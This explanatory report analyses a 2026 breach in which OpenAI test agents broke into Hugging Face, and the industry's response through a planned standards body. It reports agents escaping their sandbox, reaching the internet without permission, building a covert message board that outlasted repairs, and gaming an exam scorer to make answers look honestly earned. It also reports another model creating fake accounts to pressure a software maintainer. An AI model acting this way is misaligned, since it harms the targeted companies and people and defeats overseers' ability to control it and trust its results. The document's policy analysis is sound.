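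No human had told the agents to do this. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had been looking for the exam's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

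The exam's difficulty seems to have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes accidentally rewarded similar cheating during training. Not every agent joined in, and a few refused on the grounds that the attack was unethical.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the intrusion, and said so publicly on 21 July.

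Other developers had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In a separate test that July, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

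### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the same activity, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the system that carried their messages. Engineers repaired it, incidentally erasing the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents rebuilt the message board.

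These incidents were near misses in the strict sense, because the agents had escaped but had not yet done much damage. The people who handled the July repair did not know what the other team had seen in May. United Airlines' warning in 1974 failed to reach another airline, but this one did not even reach everyone who needed it within one company.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

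### Disaster, near miss or warning shot

The Hugging Face breach was not a visible disaster by the definition used here. It injured nobody, and OpenAI said it had not affected its products or its customers' data. The definition also counts feared harm, as at Three Mile Island, where people were afraid of what the accident itself might do to them. But the public heard about the breach only after it was over, and most of the fear since then has been about what later models might do.

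The timing of the public alarm also suggests that the breach was not the main cause. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report, dates when existential fears entered the mainstream to Amodei's 12 September essay, published more than seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

"Near miss" fits better, although the breach did some damage. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more, and Forlini points out that the next target might be a bank or a hospital. It is hard to say how close this episode came to that level of harm. The agents were trying to pass an exam and chose a target that seemed likely to help.

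OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It clearly was one for OpenAI, because the company changed how it trains and tests its models. Whether it was one for the whole industry depends on how other developers respond to it, which is harder to establish.

### What the breach can have caused

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the breach have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
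| 7 April | Anthropic discloses Mythos's hacking ability | No |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a standards body | No, since even OpenAI did not yet know |
| 17 July | Bloomberg reports that the White House is reviewing a similar plan | Almost certainly not |
| 28 July | AI staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Partly |
| By early September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discuss a standards body | Yes, but so could other events |
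| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Yes, but so could other events |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms the talks | Yes, but so could other events |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, three days before Hassabis published his plan, but OpenAI did not discover this until 20 July, so he could not have been responding to it. The White House plan also came before the discovery. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that Bloomberg reported on the plan three days after Hassabis's essay and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it.

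Much of the industry's public support for a joint body also came before rival firms knew about the breach. Kahn (2026) described the idea's momentum in *A FINRA for AI?* on 21 July. By then, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it, and Altman and Elon Musk had both called it thoughtful. However, praising a proposal requires no commitment.

The breach is a more likely cause of "Pacing the Frontier", which came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

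Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement to alarm over the breach. But on 4 June Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. The organisers may well have started work before 21 July, in which case the breach mainly brought them more signatures.

The statement included no request for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause now but wanted the option of one later. Signing therefore required little of the companies. But the signatures showed each company that senior people at the others shared the worry, which matters if no company will slow down unless it expects others to do the same.

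The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the most important case, since they could lead to an arrangement that requires the companies to give something up. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the talks had been going on for several weeks, so they probably began in August, after the breach. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* confirms that they began before Amodei's September essay.

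Hassabis had been lobbying his rivals since well before July, and the government had meanwhile given the companies another reason to talk, so the breach alone may not explain the plan.

### How the government dropped out

Hassabis had wanted a body with federal oversight, and for a while the White House seemed to agree. Kahn explains that the White House's version would have come under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. Officials got as far as drafting an executive order.

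The order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. On 14 September President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

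The theory that firms regulate themselves to avoid a law does not easily explain why the companies continued with the plan after the threat of federal rules receded. One explanation is that the threat had only been postponed, since officials had shown in June that they could freeze a model overnight and several bills were before Congress. Another is that the companies wanted federal rules and saw a voluntary body as the next best option. Lehane said that OpenAI would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risks, or "whatever we can get through".

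### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 describes four planned functions for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

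The second and third functions would fill gaps in the developers' existing arrangements, under which sharing is voluntary and each company judges its own compliance. For instance, a common reporting rule might have required OpenAI to tell its rivals in May that agents were escaping from a test, but the rule could have worked only if OpenAI's own staff had recognised the problem as reportable.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The centre was also short of leadership after its director resigned in July, about three months into the job, amid infighting over which part of the government should lead on AI.

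Membership was also unsettled. The Authority would set benchmarks to decide which models needed assessment, and the organisers did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round. The group was considering well-known people for the top jobs, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, formerly President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached all the candidates.

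The companies have not said how they would share the cost. In his July plan, Hassabis called for substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading experts and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. A budget the size of the Frontier Model Forum's would cover little of that.

The plan's biggest gap is enforcement. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Authority's powers had not been set out. The companies based the plan on FINRA, but a private Authority would have neither FINRA's legal power to shut out a company nor its federal supervision. It could withhold certification, but that would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or governments began to require certification.

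As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened. Even if it starts on time, it can't count as durable before the end of 2031.

### The charge of a cartel

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

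The accusation is plausible. The three companies would help decide which models count as frontier models, what tests those models must pass and which auditors may judge them. Stockbrokers and car makers have used joint bodies to restrain competition. Some people in the industry told The Information that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

Some features of Hassabis's original plan would reduce this danger. It exempted models below the frontier, an exemption that would cover most start-ups, and gave seats on the board to independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis told Axios that the independents should have a majority. But the companies have not said whether the Authority will keep these features, and Gomez's complaint would be much stronger if it dropped them.

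Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, and cited the airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety. The precedent is a good one for shared incident reports and common tests, though the airlines pooled their data with the regulator present. It does not cover a coordinated slowdown, because the airlines never agreed to fly less. Hassabis's plan allowed for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported one when Amodei called for it in September.

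Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, seem to have been less confident than OpenAI about the law. They proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption covers information sharing, so it would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down either.

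Nvidia objects for a different reason. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". If the danger is imaginary, a body to manage it is a waste of money at best. Developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips in a slowdown, which is a reason to treat Huang's view with caution but doesn't make him wrong. The breach also weakens his argument. It provides little evidence about human extinction, but it showed that agents can escape a test and attack a real company without anyone asking them to.

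### Critics who want more

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests. But he wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "not viable" because of conflicts of interest.

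FINRA's record gives them some support. Kahn cites a consulting firm, SLCG, that examined FINRA's power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerages. In the first year FINRA labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but the example shows how a body that depends on its members' money can have a power and not use it.

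Bengio's criticism is more damaging now than it was in July. Under Hassabis's plan, voluntary tests could have become compulsory, because the government could eventually require a model to pass them before it went on sale. Without the government, the Authority has no way to make its tests compulsory. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and officials sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry without necessarily solving the problem.

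The developers defend the plan mostly on practical grounds. Congress was unlikely to act soon and the White House had told them to go first, so without a weak body in 2027 there might have been none at all. That argument works only if a voluntary body makes later legislation easier, but the car makers' braking pledge helped persuade a regulator to reject a petition for a rule.

### What OpenAI did alone

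OpenAI faced most of the direct consequences of the breach. Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The company took the research model responsible out of use and paused some training, and Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the security work had required substantial effort and delayed its research.

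OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described this pause in its November update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, and said frontier training now ran without live internet access. Between the pause and the update, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

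OpenAI's pauses are consistent with the idea that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI was repairing its own test environment and holding back a model that had failed its own standards. It would gain from both even if no rival followed, because another breach would bring more subpoenas and embarrassment. The pauses were also short. Stopping for a couple of weeks to fix a leak sets a developer back much less than holding capabilities down for a year while rivals catch up, which no developer has done.

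The breach therefore most clearly affected OpenAI, which caused it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, but there is little evidence that the breach at OpenAI cost either of them money. If it did not, they had less reason to organise than Dow Chemical had after Bhopal.

### What the companies signed together

The joint commitments of that autumn were much vaguer than OpenAI's own measures. On 9 November ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, joined six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be valuable, but the Call set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.

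On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in September with AI leaders, including Hassabis and Huang. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed.

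*King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles: AI should serve people and the environment, caution at the frontier is common sense, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The foundation said the principles were not meant as a system of regulation. Hassabis praised them for looking "beyond regulation" to questions of value, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

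Nvidia took part even though Huang had attacked talk of AI's dangers less than three months earlier, most likely because the principles contain no specific requirements. A company could endorse all ten without changing any of its tests, so they do not count as safety cooperation in the sense used here. The Paris Call might count if its signers start sending the alerts they promised.

Roughly, the more companies an agreement included in 2026, the less it required of them. OpenAI alone stopped training, three companies planned a standards body that might later judge them, and a larger group agreed that caution is sensible.

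### Outside evaluators and three dismissals

A standards body would need developers to be frank with outsiders, and OpenAI's conduct after the breach is mixed evidence on whether they will be. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what its agents did, including their private reasoning. METR said this "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI covered those itself. Forlini adds that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

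On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

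Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right. An AI developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, especially about models that can break into other companies' systems. The researchers may also have told METR only what an evaluator needed to know. Both accounts could be true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that discourages candour.

The effect on other employees may matter more than the merits of the case. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A researcher who is unsure what it is safe to tell METR will probably tell it less, whatever OpenAI intended. Airlines dealt with a similar fear by agreeing in advance which reports could not be used to discipline employees. The Authority's planned rules on reporting incidents could include a similar protection,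 but the companies have not said whether the rules will.
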